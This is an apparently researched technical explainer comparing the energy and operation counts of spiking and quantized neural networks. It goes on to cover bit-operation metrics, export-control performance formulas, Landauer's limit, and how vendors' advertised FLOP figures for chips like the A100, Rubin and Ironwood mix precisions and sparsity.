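To pass on the number six, a neuron in the spiking network sends six spikes, while one in the quantized network sends three binary digits. The longest message grows in proportion to the number of time steps, T, in the spiking network, but only with the logarithm of T in the quantized one. This is why extra time steps add so much work for a spiking network.

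The formula for n can fail when some weights are negative, because a neuron may fire in response to early excitation and then receive inhibition that would have kept it silent had it arrived sooner. *PASCAL* (Ramesh and Srinivasan, 2025) removes this error by letting neurons emit negative spikes that cancel earlier ones and by giving each neuron a counter. It proves that the spiking network then gives exactly the same output as the quantized network it came from, using as many time steps as the quantized network has quantization steps. Even without this correction, the two kinds of network can perform almost equally well. Yan and colleagues trained quantized versions of VGG16, an image-recognition network, and copied the weights into spiking versions. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, the accuracy of the two versions differed by less than 0.2 percentage points at every number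 of steps from three to eight.

The pairing also assumes that only the number of spikes matters. If their timing carries information too, T steps allow up to 2^T distinct patterns instead of T + 1 counts, and the quantized network may need more bits to match the spiking network.

### The price of sending a spike

Yan and colleagues then compare the energy use of the paired networks, including arithmetic, weight reads and traffic between the cores of a chip. They assume that sending a single spike to a neighbouring core takes 3 pJ, a published average for Intel's neuromorphic chip Loihi that includes the routing information each spike needs. A network that sends all its values in a fixed order, zeros included, does not need to send routing information, and this takes 0.25 pJ per bit, which they measured on a 22-nanometre process. Sending a three-bit number this way therefore takes 0.75 pJ,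 a quarter of the energy needed to send one spike.

Activations in their comparison network are zero 80% of the time. For spiking networks with time windows of one to seven steps, the break-even points they report all come to 0.2 to 0.33 spikes per connection, about a fifteenth to a twenty-fifth of what the standard formula allows. They usually express the limit as a firing rate. In their abstract, the limit is 6.4% for spiking networks with five to ten steps, while in their results it is 5.4% for windows longer than five steps and 4.6% for seven steps with 8-bit weights.

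The table shows the effect of this on VGG16 with CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. The saving by the standard formula is calculated from their average firing rates. The last column gives their own estimate of the spiking network's energy use divided by its quantized counterpart's, so values above 1 mean the spiking network uses more.

| Time steps | Bits in the quantized network | Spiking accuracy | Firing rate | Spikes per connection | Saving by the standard formula | Spiking ÷ quantized energy |
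|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 82.1% | 5.5% | 0.16 | 31× | 0.98 |
| 4 | 3 | 90.7% | 6.4% | 0.26 | 20× | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3 | 91.8% | 7.1% | 0.36 | 14× | 1.41 |
| 6 | 3 | 92.9% | 7.7% | 0.46 | 11× | 1.83 |
| 7 | 3 | 93.1% | 8.2% | 0.57 | 8.9× | 2.25 |
| 8 | 4 | 92.9% | 8.5% | 0.68 | 7.5× | 1.97 |

The spiking network beats the quantized network only at three steps, by 2%, and its accuracy there is 11 points lower than at seven steps. The ratio falls slightly at eight steps because the quantized network needs a fourth bit.

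The difference between multiplying and adding hardly affects the last column. Yan and colleagues assume here that both networks fetch each weight once and reuse it across the whole image, so most of the remaining energy goes to moving data, at 3 pJ per spike and 0.25 pJ per bit. The quantized network's energy therefore rises almost exactly in proportion to its number of bits, and the spiking network's in proportion to its number of spikes. The two networks use the same energy when the number of spikes per connection is about a twelfth of the number of bits.

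This makes the conclusion sensitive to one ratio, which combines a published figure for one chip with a measurement on another manufacturing process. If sending a spike took 1.5 pJ instead of 3, the ratios in the last column would roughly halve. The spiking network would then use less energy at three to six steps and close to the same amount at seven and eight.

### The memory of the neuron itself

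A spiking neuron must also remember its running total, or membrane potential, from one step to the next. Shen and colleagues account for this in a comparison of three transformers with 29.68 million parameters each. They count the quantized transformer's multiplications as repeated additions, since multiplying a weight by a four-bit number means adding a shifted copy of the weight for each bit that is 1.

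| Transformer | Arithmetic | Memory | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 41.77 mJ | 1.39 mJ | 43.16 mJ |
| Quantized | 16.34 mJ | 0.17 mJ | 16.51 mJ |
| Spiking | 11.57 mJ | 5.59 mJ | 17.16 mJ |

The spiking transformer uses 29% less energy on arithmetic than the quantized one but 33 times as much on memory, so its total is 4% higher. The memory figures imply four time steps and four-bit activations. The spiking network stores a 32-bit potential at each of the four steps, or 128 bits in total, while the quantized network stores four bits.

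The result also depends on the old energy figures. Shen and colleagues assign 0.9 pJ to each addition in the quantized network, although that is the energy of a floating-point addition. Their total implies about 1.8 pJ for each four-bit MAC, six times Horowitz's figure for an eight-bit one. With 0.3 pJ for a MAC and 0.1 pJ for an accumulate, the quantized total would fall to about 2.9 mJ and the spiking total to about 6.9 mJ. The gap would widen from 4% to more than a factor of two, because the energy used for memory would stay the same.

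A spiking network can reduce its memory energy too. Sun and colleagues store both weights and membrane potentials in four bits, and lose at most 2.59 points of accuracy on seven benchmarks. Four-bit potentials would reduce the spiking transformer's memory energy from 5.59 to about 0.7 mJ and its total to about 2 mJ, less than the quantized network's 2.9 mJ. The spiking network has then gone from near parity to clearly worse to better, with no change in the number of operations either network performs. None of these totals includes the energy of reading the weights, which dominates the estimates of Sun and colleagues.

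### Where spiking networks save energy

An input that doesn't spike requires neither a weight read nor an addition, so sparsity still saves energy when memory access is counted. In the model of Yan and colleagues, a spiking network with two time steps and a firing rate of 2% uses 551 pJ for each neuron's output, against 1,048 pJ for its quantized counterpart. They calculate that a smartwatch running the spiking network continuously would last 20.2 hours on a charge, compared with 10.6 hours for the quantized one. With 32 steps and a firing rate of 20%, settings that researchers use to reach high accuracy, the watch would last about nine minutes, less than a tenth as long as with the quantized network.

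Chip layout matters too. Spiking networks do better when a chip places connected neurons on the same core. Spikes then hardly travel, so most of the energy goes to reading weights, and a spiking network reads a weight only when a spike arrives.

Researchers are also making the networks sparser. Ma and colleagues shut a neuron down for the rest of an input once its potential falls below a negative threshold, since it is then unlikely to fire soon. This halves the synaptic operations of their spiking ResNet-18, from 0.30 to 0.15 billion, and lowers its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.64% to 95.34%. The average connection then carries about 0.27 spikes per image instead of 0.54, which is within the range where Yan and colleagues find the break-even points.

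The brain is even sparser. At Carlsmith's average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, a synapse carries 0.01 to 0.1 spikes in the tenth of a second that Merkle allowed for recognizing an image. Even the strictest of these break-even points is twice the top of that range. There is therefore a good case for event-driven hardware in a chip that imitates the brain spike by spike, but a quantized network might or might not be able to do the same task with fewer connections.

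Kranzlmüller and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about spiking networks, partly because they measure capacity differently. They count the largest number of regions into which a network could divide its possible inputs, with a separate response for each region. By their upper bounds, an ordinary neuron adds one bit to this capacity, for being active or inactive, while a spiking neuron adds one bit per time step. Over 100 steps, a spiking neuron therefore counts for 100 bits, compared with seven under Yan and colleagues' pairing.

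In the paper's base settings, a spiking network with 15 hidden neurons runs for 100 steps with half its neurons silent, and an ordinary network with five hidden layers of 15 neurons processes the whole series at once. By the paper's formulas, the spiking network uses about 14 times as much energy but is still rated more efficient, because it is credited with 20 times the capacity. If the ordinary network had 100 layers, the upper bounds on the two networks' capacity would be equal. The spiking network would then use about 2.2 times as much energy, and more than 82% of its neurons would have to be silent for it to use less. When Kranzlmüller and colleagues counted the regions of small random networks with equal upper bounds, the ordinary network's regions grew much faster with width than the spiking network's, so the bounds probably overstate what spiking networks can do.

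All of these comparisons estimate energy by multiplying the number of operations by an energy per operation. None of them ran both networks on chips and measured the electricity used, and Kranzlmüller and colleagues warn that hardware measurements can differ considerably from such estimates. Song and Stratigopoulos implemented one circuit of their proposed design on a programmable chip to show that it needs no multiplier, but didn't measure its power. Spiking networks can also use less energy on real hardware than the estimates suggest. Ma and colleagues cite a neuromorphic design that uses less than 0.06 pJ per synaptic operation, a fifteenth of the standard figure, but the energy figures for their own networks still work out at about 0.9 pJ per operation.

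## How can operations of different precision be put on one scale?

A multiply-accumulate (MAC) on two 32-bit floating-point numbers takes about 15 times as much energy as one on two 8-bit integers, yet each counts as one MAC. Several published rules correct for this by weighting each operation by its bit widths, but the weights differ. Going from 8-bit to 32-bit numbers multiplies the weight by 16 under the most common rule, but only by 4 under the rule in US export controls.

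### Adders and multipliers

A chip adds binary numbers much as people add on paper, column by column from the right. In each column, a small circuit called a full adder takes in three bits (one digit from each number and the carry from the previous column) and outputs two bits, a digit of the sum and a new carry. Adding two b-bit numbers therefore takes about b full adders.

Long multiplication produces one row for each digit of the second number. Multiplying 13 by 11, or 1101 by 1011 in binary, gives the rows 1101, 1101, 0000 and 1101, each shifted one place left of the one before, which add up to 10001111, or 143. The rows contain 4 × 4 = 16 digits. A chip produces each digit with an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and then adds up the columns. Two b-bit numbers give b² digits, so doubling the width of both numbers quadruples the work.

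*PokeBNN* (Zhang, Zhang and Lew, 2021), a paper on image-recognition networks that use mostly one-bit numbers, shows that the number of full adders in a MAC is the product of the two bit widths. Multiplying an I-bit number by a J-bit number gives I × J one-bit products, which the chip must add to the running total. Each full adder takes in three bits and returns two, so it removes one bit. The new running total is as long as the old one, so the chip needs I × J adders to remove the I × J extra bits. For two 8-bit numbers, 48 adders reduce the 64 one-bit products to a 16-bit product, and another 16 add it to the total.

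Zhang and colleagues call the resulting measure arithmetic computation effort, or ACE:

ACE = Σ n(i, j) × i × j

Here n(i, j) is the number of MACs that multiply an i-bit number by a j-bit number. If all weights in a network have the same width and all activations do too, ACE reduces to the usual bit-operation count:

bit-operations = MACs × weight bits × activation bits

For integers, the product rule also gives the number of one-bit multiplications that a machine with only one-bit arithmetic would have to do. The product of two 8-bit matrices is the sum of 64 products of one-bit matrices, each shifted to its place value.

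The work needed to multiply by a weight depends on the weight's value as well as its bit width. *Computational Complexity Evaluation of Neural Network Applications in Signal Processing* (2022) therefore counts additions and shifts. Multiplying by a b-bit weight means adding up at most b shifted copies of the other number, which takes at most b − 1 additions. Multiplying by a power of two takes only a shift, and the paper finds counts about eight times lower for networks restricted to such weights. The product rule gives restricted and unrestricted networks the same score when their bit widths are equal.

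### The running total

The argument with full adders leaves out the extra circuits a chip needs to pass a carry into the upper digits of the running total, where the product has no digits to add. These circuits matter little for 32-bit numbers but a great deal for one-bit numbers.

Baskin, Schwartz and colleagues (2018), in *UNIQ*, give a formula that includes the total. They consider a convolutional layer, which slides small filters over an image, with n input channels, m output channels and filters of k × k weights. Each output value is a sum of nk² products. If the activations have b_a bits and the weights b_w bits, a product is at most about 2^(b_a + b_w), and the sum is at most nk² times as large. The total therefore needs b_a + b_w + log₂(nk²) bits. Counting one multiplication and one addition of that width for each product gives, for each position of the filters,

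bit-operations ≈ m n k² × (b_a b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂(nk²))

For a fully connected layer, k is 1. The table applies both formulas to a neuron with 1,000 inputs.

| Bits in weights and activations | Product rule, per MAC | With the running total, per MAC | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 1,098 | 1.07 |
| 8 | 64 | 90 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 34 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 |

Going from eight bits to one reduces the count 64-fold under the product rule but only sevenfold under the fuller formula. The fuller formula somewhat overstates the work. For an 8-bit multiplication, it counts 64 operations and then adds the whole width of the total, but the 64 already include adding the product's 16 bits, as the adder argument shows. Leaving out b_a + b_w would give 74 instead of 90 for eight bits, and 11 instead of 13 for one bit.

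Chips may use wider totals than they need. According to *Energy awareness in low precision neural networks* (2022), designers commonly choose 32 bits so that the same circuit can handle weights and activations of several widths. For the ResNets the paper examines, 17 bits are enough with 2-bit numbers and 21 with 4-bit numbers. The formula for the width of the total gives the same results for a layer with 512 input channels and 3 × 3 filters, the widest kind in ResNet-18.

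Papers report both counts as "BOPs". *QONNX* (2022), which describes a file format for quantized networks, lists a small network for recognizing handwritten digits with 59,008 MACs. At one bit for weights and activations, it lists 59,008 BOPs, which is the plain product of the MACs and the two bit widths. Layers of 784, 64, 64, 64 and 10 units give exactly this number of MACs, and for them the formula of Baskin and colleagues gives about 712,000 BOPs, twelve times as many.

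Another version of the formula allows for pruning, which sets some weights to zero. In *End-to-end codesign of Hessian-aware quantized neural networks for FPGAs and ASICs* (2023), the count for a fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs is

bit-operations ≈ m n × ((1 − f) b_a b_w + b_a + b_w + log₂ n)

where f is the fraction of weights that are zero. Only the multiplication term shrinks. With 8-bit numbers, 1,000 inputs and 90% of the weights pruned, the count per connection falls from 90 to 32, so removing nine-tenths of the weights saves less than two-thirds of the bit-operations. Even a layer with no weights left would score 26 per connection. A circuit that skips a multiplication has no product to add, so the additions ought to shrink too.

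Baskin and colleagues also count memory access, adding one bit-operation for each bit of a weight that the chip fetches from external memory. They assume that it fetches each weight only once. For ResNet-18 at 32 bits, this adds 0.4 billion bit-operations to a total of 1,920 billion. One bit-operation per bit is far too low for predicting energy. Reading one bit from the 16-megabyte cache assumed in *STEP* takes more than 600 times the energy of a bit-operation, as estimated from Horowitz's figures for an 8-bit MAC.

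### Floating-point formats

The product rule fits integers better than floating-point numbers, because a chip multiplies only part of a floating-point number. An FP32 number has a sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 stored bits for the significand (the significant digits), which also has a leading 1 that isn't stored. To multiply 1.5 × 2³ by 1.25 × 2⁴, the chip multiplies 1.5 by 1.25 and adds the exponents, which gives 1.875 × 2⁷. An FP32 multiplication therefore involves 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, while the product rule gives 32 × 32 = 1,024.

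The mismatch is larger for 16-bit formats. Counting the implicit bit, FP16 has 11 significant bits, and bfloat16, which has the same exponent range as FP32, has 8. Multiplying two FP16 numbers takes 121 digit products and multiplying two bfloat16 numbers takes 64, but the rule gives 256 for both.

Addition has the opposite problem. Before a chip can add two floating-point numbers, it has to shift one until the exponents agree, and afterwards it has to round the result and shift it back into standard form. A floating-point addition therefore takes much more work than an integer addition of the same width, and the product rule doesn't account for that either.

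In practice the two errors roughly cancel. Zhang and colleagues reproduce published energy figures for a 7-nanometre process. From these, the energy of one multiplication plus one addition works out at between 1.25 and 1.95 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule) per bit-operation for FP32, FP16, bfloat16, 32-bit integers, and 8-bit integers added to a 32-bit total. Counting only the significands would make the figures less consistent, with a bfloat16 MAC taking 5 femtojoules per bit-operation and an 8-bit integer MAC about 1.6.

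Zhang and colleagues therefore apply ACE to floating-point formats unchanged. They report a correlation of 0.992 between ACE and the energy of addition and multiplication at 7 nanometres, and 0.946 at 45 nanometres. A high correlation is easy to get with so few formats and a 20-fold difference in energy between the largest and the smallest, so the narrow range of energy per bit-operation is better evidence.

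Their case for ACE as a measure of energy use also assumes that arithmetic accounts for most of it. They argue that a chip like Google's TPU spreads the energy for control over 16,000 to 64,000 simultaneous operations. That addresses control, but ACE leaves out data movement, which the estimates in the previous section suggest can take more energy than the arithmetic.

### Time steps in the Bit Budget

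The product rule gives 8 bit-operations when a one-bit spike meets an 8-bit weight, but a spiking network usually repeats this over several time steps. Shen, Zhao and colleagues, in *Are Conventional SNNs Really Efficient?*, multiply by the number of steps and call the result the Bit Budget:

Bit Budget = T × b_w × b_s

Here T is the number of time steps, b_w the bits in a weight and b_s the bits in a spike. Ordinary spikes have one bit, but the formula also covers neurons that send graded pulses. Four steps of one-bit spikes with 8-bit weights give a budget of 32, and so does one step of 4-bit pulses with the same weights.

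They tested the measure on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The energy per synaptic operation rose roughly in proportion to the budget. Speed on CIFAR-10 also followed the budget closely, however they divided it between steps and bits per spike.

| Bit Budget, with 8-bit weights | Split between steps and spike bits | Images per second | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
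| 32 | 4 steps, 1 bit | 342 | 95.45% |
| 32 | 2 steps, 2 bits | 344 | 95.84% |
| 32 | 1 step, 4 bits | 343 | 96.41% |
| 64 | 8 steps, 1 bit | 155 | 95.47% |
| 64 | 2 steps, 4 bits | 155 | 96.43% |
| 64 | 1 step, 8 bits | 155 | 96.51% |

All of these networks have 8-bit weights, so the speed test supports treating a time step and a spike bit as equivalent, but it doesn't test the weight term. Doubling the budget cut the speed by a factor of 2.2, slightly more than the formula implies.

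Shen and colleagues describe a spiking network with T steps as comparable to a quantized network with T-bit activations. The amount of computation is comparable, because both add a weight up to T times, but the activations generally can't represent the same number of values. A T-bit number has 2^T possible values, while a count of spikes over T steps has only T + 1, or log₂(T + 1) bits, as in Yan and colleagues' pairing. With eight steps that is nine values, compared with 256 for an 8-bit activation, although both have a Bit Budget of 64 with 8-bit weights.

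The extra cost of sending a number as a count of spikes is therefore

T / log₂(T + 1)

The ratio of the spiking network's Bit Budget to the quantized network's is 1 for one step, 2.3 for seven steps and about 32 for 255 steps. A network that counts spikes needs 255 steps to match all 256 values of an 8-bit activation, so its Bit Budget is 255 × 8 = 2,040, compared with 64 for the quantized network.

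A spiking neuron can represent values more precisely if the order of its input spikes matters. If its potential halves between time steps and it has not yet fired, each input spike counts half as much as one arriving a step later, like successive binary digits. The network still has to learn to use the order.

Whether extra steps or extra bits per spike improve accuracy more depends on the task. On CIFAR-10, which consists of still images, extra bits improved accuracy and extra steps hardly did. On CIFAR10-DVS, which consists of similar images recorded by a camera that detects changes in brightness over time, the FPGA version scored 80.3% with 16 steps of one-bit spikes and 51.3% with two steps of 8-bit pulses. Both configurations had a budget of 128 and nearly identical latency.

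The Bit Budget treats every connection as active at every time step. For a whole network, Shen and colleagues give one total that counts all connections and another that multiplies by the firing rate, for hardware that computes only when a spike arrives. For a spiking transformer with four time steps, these totals are 516 billion and 159 billion bit-operations per image. Both totals are calculated with the network's 32-bit weights treated as 16-bit, on the assumption that bfloat16 would lose no accuracy. At 32 bits they would be twice as large.

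### Linear rules

Other measures grow in proportion to bit width instead of its square. Earlier researchers on one-bit networks often added 1/64 of the one-bit operations to the FLOP count, because a 64-bit processor can perform 64 one-bit operations in the time of one double-precision operation. Zhang and colleagues call this measure CPU64 and extend it to integers, with a weight of 1/8 for an 8-bit MAC and 1/16 for a 4-bit MAC.

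The linear rule describes speed. A register or memory channel of fixed width holds eight times as many one-bit numbers as 8-bit numbers, so a processor often runs eight times faster with one-bit numbers. Zhang and colleagues note that Nvidia's Ampere chips show this eightfold gain for integers, whereas the product rule would give a factor of 64. The linear rule fits energy less well, and its correlation with the 7-nanometre figures is only 0.703.

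US export controls on AI chips also use a linear rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rewrote entry 3A090 of the control list, which covers advanced chips. The entry, now part of the eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, rates a chip by its total processing performance:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of MACs per second. According to the technical notes, the factor of 2 is there because industry datasheets usually count a MAC as two operations. The bit length is that of the wider of the two numbers multiplied, and a chip that supports several widths is rated at the one that gives the highest result. For chips that can skip zeros, the notes specify the rate for dense matrices, where the chip skips nothing.

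A chip that performs 300 trillion FP16 operations per second, or 150 MacTOPS, scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, which is one of the entry's thresholds. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second gets the same score. If a chip's speed doubles each time the bit width halves, its rating is the same at every width, which is convenient for a regulator. Under the product rule, the FP16 chip would perform 38,400 trillion bit-operations per second and the 8-bit chip 19,200 trillion.

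Exporters still have to use this definition. In *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*, the bureau asks them for the total processing performance "as defined in 3A090". *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published in November, tightens the rules for data centres and for some destination countries, but its summary lists no change to the formula.

An older US measure, composite theoretical performance, also took short numbers into account. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced it with adjusted peak performance because the old formula did not distinguish well enough between ordinary computers and specialized vector machines. The new measure counts only floating-point additions and multiplications on numbers of 64 bits or more, so a chip that handles only 8-bit numbers scores zero.

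The table compares the values the rules give for a single operation. The energy figures come from the 7-nanometre data that Zhang and colleagues reproduce, with 32-bit running totals.

| Rule | FP32 MAC | INT8 MAC | One-bit spike and 8-bit weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product rule, ACE, or Bit Budget for one step | 1,024 | 64 | 8 |
| Product rule plus running total, 1,000 inputs | 1,098 | 90 | 27 |
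| CPU64 | 1 | 1/8 | no value |
| Total processing performance | 64 | 16 | 16, if it counts as a MAC |
| Adjusted peak performance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Energy of the arithmetic, in femtojoules | 1,690 | 100 | 30 |

An FP32 MAC uses 17 times as much energy as an 8-bit MAC. The product rule gives a ratio of 16, the fuller formula 12, and total processing performance only 4. An 8-bit MAC uses 3.3 times as much energy as processing a spike. The fuller formula also gives 3.3, but the product rule gives 8, because most of the work in processing a spike is updating the total.

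The choice of rule can change the result considerably. A machine that performs 10^15 FP32 MACs per second is equivalent to 1.6×10^16 8-bit MACs per second by the product rule, but to 4×10^15 by the export rule. The product rule is better for comparing the energy of arithmetic on wide numbers, and a linear rule is better for estimating how fast an existing processor will run at a lower precision. Neither rule can be used to determine whether the lower precision is enough for the task.

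### Bit erasures

A bit-operation is easy to confuse with a bit erasure, the unit in Landauer's principle. Rolf Landauer argued in 1961 that erasing one bit must release at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this minimum is 1.38×10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3.0×10^-21 joules.

A bit-operation does not have to erase information. If a chip multiplies two 8-bit integers, adds the product to a running total, and keeps both integers in memory, it has performed 64 bit-operations but lost no information, because the old total can be recovered by subtracting the product from the new one. In practice, chips do erase bits, because they overwrite intermediate results. Carlsmith cites an estimate of 8n² erased bits for an n-bit multiplication, or eight per bit-operation.

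Sandberg used Landauer's limit to divide the brain's power, 20 watts, by 1.3×10^-21 joules, and concluded that the brain can perform at most 1.6×10^22 irreversible operations per second. The energy figure is too low because it uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm. With 3.0×10^-21 joules, the limit is about 6.7×10^21 erasures per second.

The correction also narrows the gap he found between the limit and the computation needed to simulate the brain's synapses. He divided his total among 10^11 neurons with 8,000 synapses each, which gave 20 million operations per second per synapse. Simulating a synapse as a compartment with the Hodgkin-Huxley equations takes 1.2 million FLOP per second, which he calculated was a factor of 16.6 below the limit. The corrected figures are 8.4 million erasures per second per synapse and a factor of 7. A computer at body temperature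 that ran on 20 watts and simulated every synapse this way could therefore erase only seven bits per FLOP. An FP32 multiplication, with its 24-bit significands, erases 4,608 bits by the 8n² estimate.

The limit is on bit erasures per second, so the number of operations it allows depends on their precision. If an FP32 multiplication erases 4,608 bits and an 8-bit multiplication erases 512, then 6.7×10^21 erasures per second allow 1.5×10^18 FP32 multiplications or 1.3×10^19 8-bit multiplications per second. These figures apply only to conventional arithmetic at body temperature, because reversible computing could in principle avoid most of the erasures and a colder computer would need less energy for each one.

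The brain may also erase far fewer bits than its energy supply would allow. Sandberg cites a study in which a network of theta neurons, a simple neuron model, loses about one bit of information per neuron for each spike. At that rate, 10^11 neurons each spiking once per second would lose 10^11 bits per second. Erasing them would take at least 3×10^-10 watts, about a seventy-billionth of what the brain uses. Sandberg gives 1.3×10^-10 watts because he uses the same low energy figure.

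## What do a chip's advertised operations per second mean?

A chip's advertised speed is its peak throughput, the number of operations it would perform per second if every arithmetic unit were busy in every clock cycle. Makers calculate it from the design:

peak throughput = arithmetic units × operations per unit per cycle × cycles per second

Nvidia (2020), in *NVIDIA Ampere Architecture In-Depth*, gives the figures needed to calculate the operations per second of the A100, a graphics processor (GPU) it launched that year. The chip has 108 processing blocks with four matrix units each, and each matrix unit can perform 256 multiply-accumulates (MACs) on 16-bit numbers per cycle. The total is 110,592 MACs per cycle. Nvidia counts each MAC as two operations and assumes the chip runs at about 1.41 billion cycles per second, its highest speed, called the boost clock. This gives 312 trillion FLOP/s,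 or 312 teraflops.

### Bit width, zeros and the factor of two

The A100 can also perform 624 trillion operations per second on 8-bit integers, 1,248 trillion on 4-bit integers and 4,992 trillion on single bits. Its speed therefore follows the linear rule of the export controls from 16 bits down to one.

A format's name describes only the numbers being multiplied. Nvidia's table of the A100's formats shows that the chip adds up FP16 products in FP32 and 8-bit integer products in 32-bit integers. The name TF32 is more misleading, because the chip reads FP32 numbers and returns FP32 results but multiplies with only 19 bits (one for the sign, eight for the exponent and ten for the significand). This makes TF32 eight times as fast as true FP32 on the A100.

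Datasheets often add a higher figure "with sparsity". On the A100, this requires a network in which at most two of every four neighbouring weights are nonzero. The chip skips the zeros and so processes the weights twice as fast. Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had performed them, so 312 teraflops become 624 "effective" teraflops. *NeuroBench* uses "effective" in the opposite sense, for a count that leaves out the zeros.

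To get the higher speed, developers have to train a network, set half its weights to zero in the required pattern, and train it again. Nvidia reports almost no loss of accuracy across dozens of networks, but its results cover only running trained networks. It described using sparsity to speed up training as a research topic. Nvidia's datasheet for A100 servers (Nvidia, 2020) gives AI speeds only with sparsity. It lists an eight-GPU server at 5 petaflops (5×10^15 FLOP/s) in FP16, but a network with ordinary dense weights can use at most 2.5 petaflops.

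The factor of two between MACs and operations causes less trouble, because Google and Nvidia both count a MAC as two operations. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, count a 128 × 128 grid of multipliers and adders as performing 32,768 operations per cycle, two for each of its 16,384 positions.

### From the A100 to the Rubin

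Nvidia's newest data-centre GPU is the Rubin, which it sells in racks of 72. The table lists peak rates, in trillions of operations per second, from Nvidia's datasheets for the A100 (2021) and the Rubin platform (June 2026). FP8, FP6 and NVFP4 are floating-point formats of eight, six and four bits. A dash means the datasheet has no figure.

| Format | A100, dense | A100, sparse | Rubin, dense | Rubin, sparse | Gain, dense |
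|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64, general units | 9.7 | – | 33 | – | 3.4× |
| FP64, matrix units | 19.5 | – | 200 (emulated) | – | 10× |
| FP32, general units | 19.5 | – | 130 | – | 6.7× |
| FP32, matrix units | – | – | 400 (emulated) | – | – |
| TF32 | 156 | 312 | 2,000 | – | 13× |
| FP16 or bfloat16 | 312 | 624 | 4,000 | – | 13× |
| INT8 | 624 | 1,248 | 250 | – | 0.4× |
| FP8 or FP6 | – | – | 17,500 | – | – |
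| INT4 | 1,248 | 2,496 | – | – | – |
| NVFP4 | – | – | 35,000 | 50,000 | 28× over INT4 |

The emulated rates come from algorithms that imitate wide arithmetic on the matrix units.

Nvidia advertised the A100 with "312 teraFLOPS of deep learning performance" and advertises the Rubin with up to 50 petaflops, 160 times as much. The A100 figure is for dense 16-bit numbers, and the Rubin figure is for sparse 4-bit numbers. At 16 bits, the Rubin is 12.8 times as fast as the A100. Moving from 16 to 4 bits multiplies its figure by 8.75, and sparsity multiplies it by another 1.43. On a logarithmic scale, half of the advertised gain comes from faster hardware at the same precision, 43% from narrower numbers and 7% from counting operations on zeros.

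The narrower formats gained so much because the Rubin no longer follows the linear rule. Halving the bit width doubles the speed on the A100, but the Rubin performs 4.4 times as many operations in FP8 as in FP16. Rated INT8 speed fell, so an A100 should run an INT8 network 2.5 times as fast as a Rubin. The Rubin's "8-bit operations per second" could therefore mean either 2.5×10^14 in INT8 or 1.75×10^16 in FP8, a 70-fold difference.

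Narrow number formats do benefit anyone whose network works well in four bits, but developers take time to adopt them. Epoch AI worked out the training formats of published models from their code and reports, and found that new formats took three to four years to spread (*Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles*, 2025).

### The trend by number format

Epoch AI also tracks the speed of AI hardware over time, using a dataset of more than 180 accelerators. The speeds come from datasheets, so the trends are in peak throughput. Rahman (2024), in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, used these data to estimate that performance in 16-bit floating point grows by 36% a year, and found a similar trend in FP32. At 36% a year, performance would grow 6.3-fold in six years, about half the 16-bit gain from the A100 to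 the Rubin.

New formats and matrix units added to this. In its latest analysis by number format, Epoch AI finds that, compared with FP32 on their general units, chips run about 6 times as fast in TF32, 11 times as fast in 16-bit formats on matrix units, and 13 times as fast in INT8. It attributes about half of the overall improvement since then to the new formats, a similar share to that in the comparison of the two Nvidia chips.

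Growth from using narrower numbers is limited, because a chip that already works in four bits can halve their width only twice more. A forecaster who extends a trend in advertised figures therefore assumes a gain that hardware makers can't repeat for long.

Epoch AI says the H100, Nvidia's successor to the A100, is 59 times faster in INT8 than in FP32. But its table lists 2×10^15 operations per second in INT8 and 6.7×10^13 in FP32, a factor of 30. The 59 presumably comes from comparing the sparse INT8 rating, which would be twice as high, with the dense FP32 rating.

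The INT8 series also no longer shows how fast new chips are at 8-bit arithmetic. It lists Nvidia's 2024 B200 at 4.5×10^15 operations per second and the 2025 Blackwell Ultra at 1.6×10^14, a 28-fold drop. Nvidia has moved its 8-bit arithmetic to FP8, for which the analysis has no series.

### Unlike precisions side by side

Makers often compare a new chip in a narrow number format with an old one in a wide format. Nvidia advertised the A100 as up to 20 times as fast as its predecessor, the V100. That figure compares the A100's speed in TF32 with sparsity to the V100's 15.7 teraflops in FP32. When both chips use dense FP16, the gain is 2.5-fold. A chart in the A100 datasheet shows the chip running BERT-Large, a language model, 249 times as fast as two server processors. According to the small print, the server processors computed in FP32 and the A100 in INT8 with sparsity. The chart measures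 completed work, but its speedup combines the gain from the chip with the gain from changing the network.

Ironwood is a version of Google's AI chip, the TPU. In *Ironwood* (2025), Google said that a group of 9,216 of these chips reaches 42.5 exaflops (42.5×10^18 FLOP/s), and claimed "more than 24x the compute power" of El Capitan, the top-ranked supercomputer, at 1.7 exaflops. Data Center Dynamics pointed out that Google's figure was for FP8 and El Capitan's for FP64.

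Google also compared a theoretical peak with a measured speed. It multiplied the peak of one chip by 9,216, while El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops was measured on LINPACK, the benchmark behind the TOP500 ranking of supercomputers. *Colossus versus El Capitan* gives El Capitan's theoretical peak in FP64 as 2.746 exaflops. The analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, quoted by TechRadar, calculated that El Capitan peaks at 87.36 exaflops in FP8, 2.05 times as much as the Ironwood group. Google's claim was therefore off by a factor of about 50. Bit width accounts for a factor of 32, and the difference between peak and measured speed accounts for a factor of 1.6.

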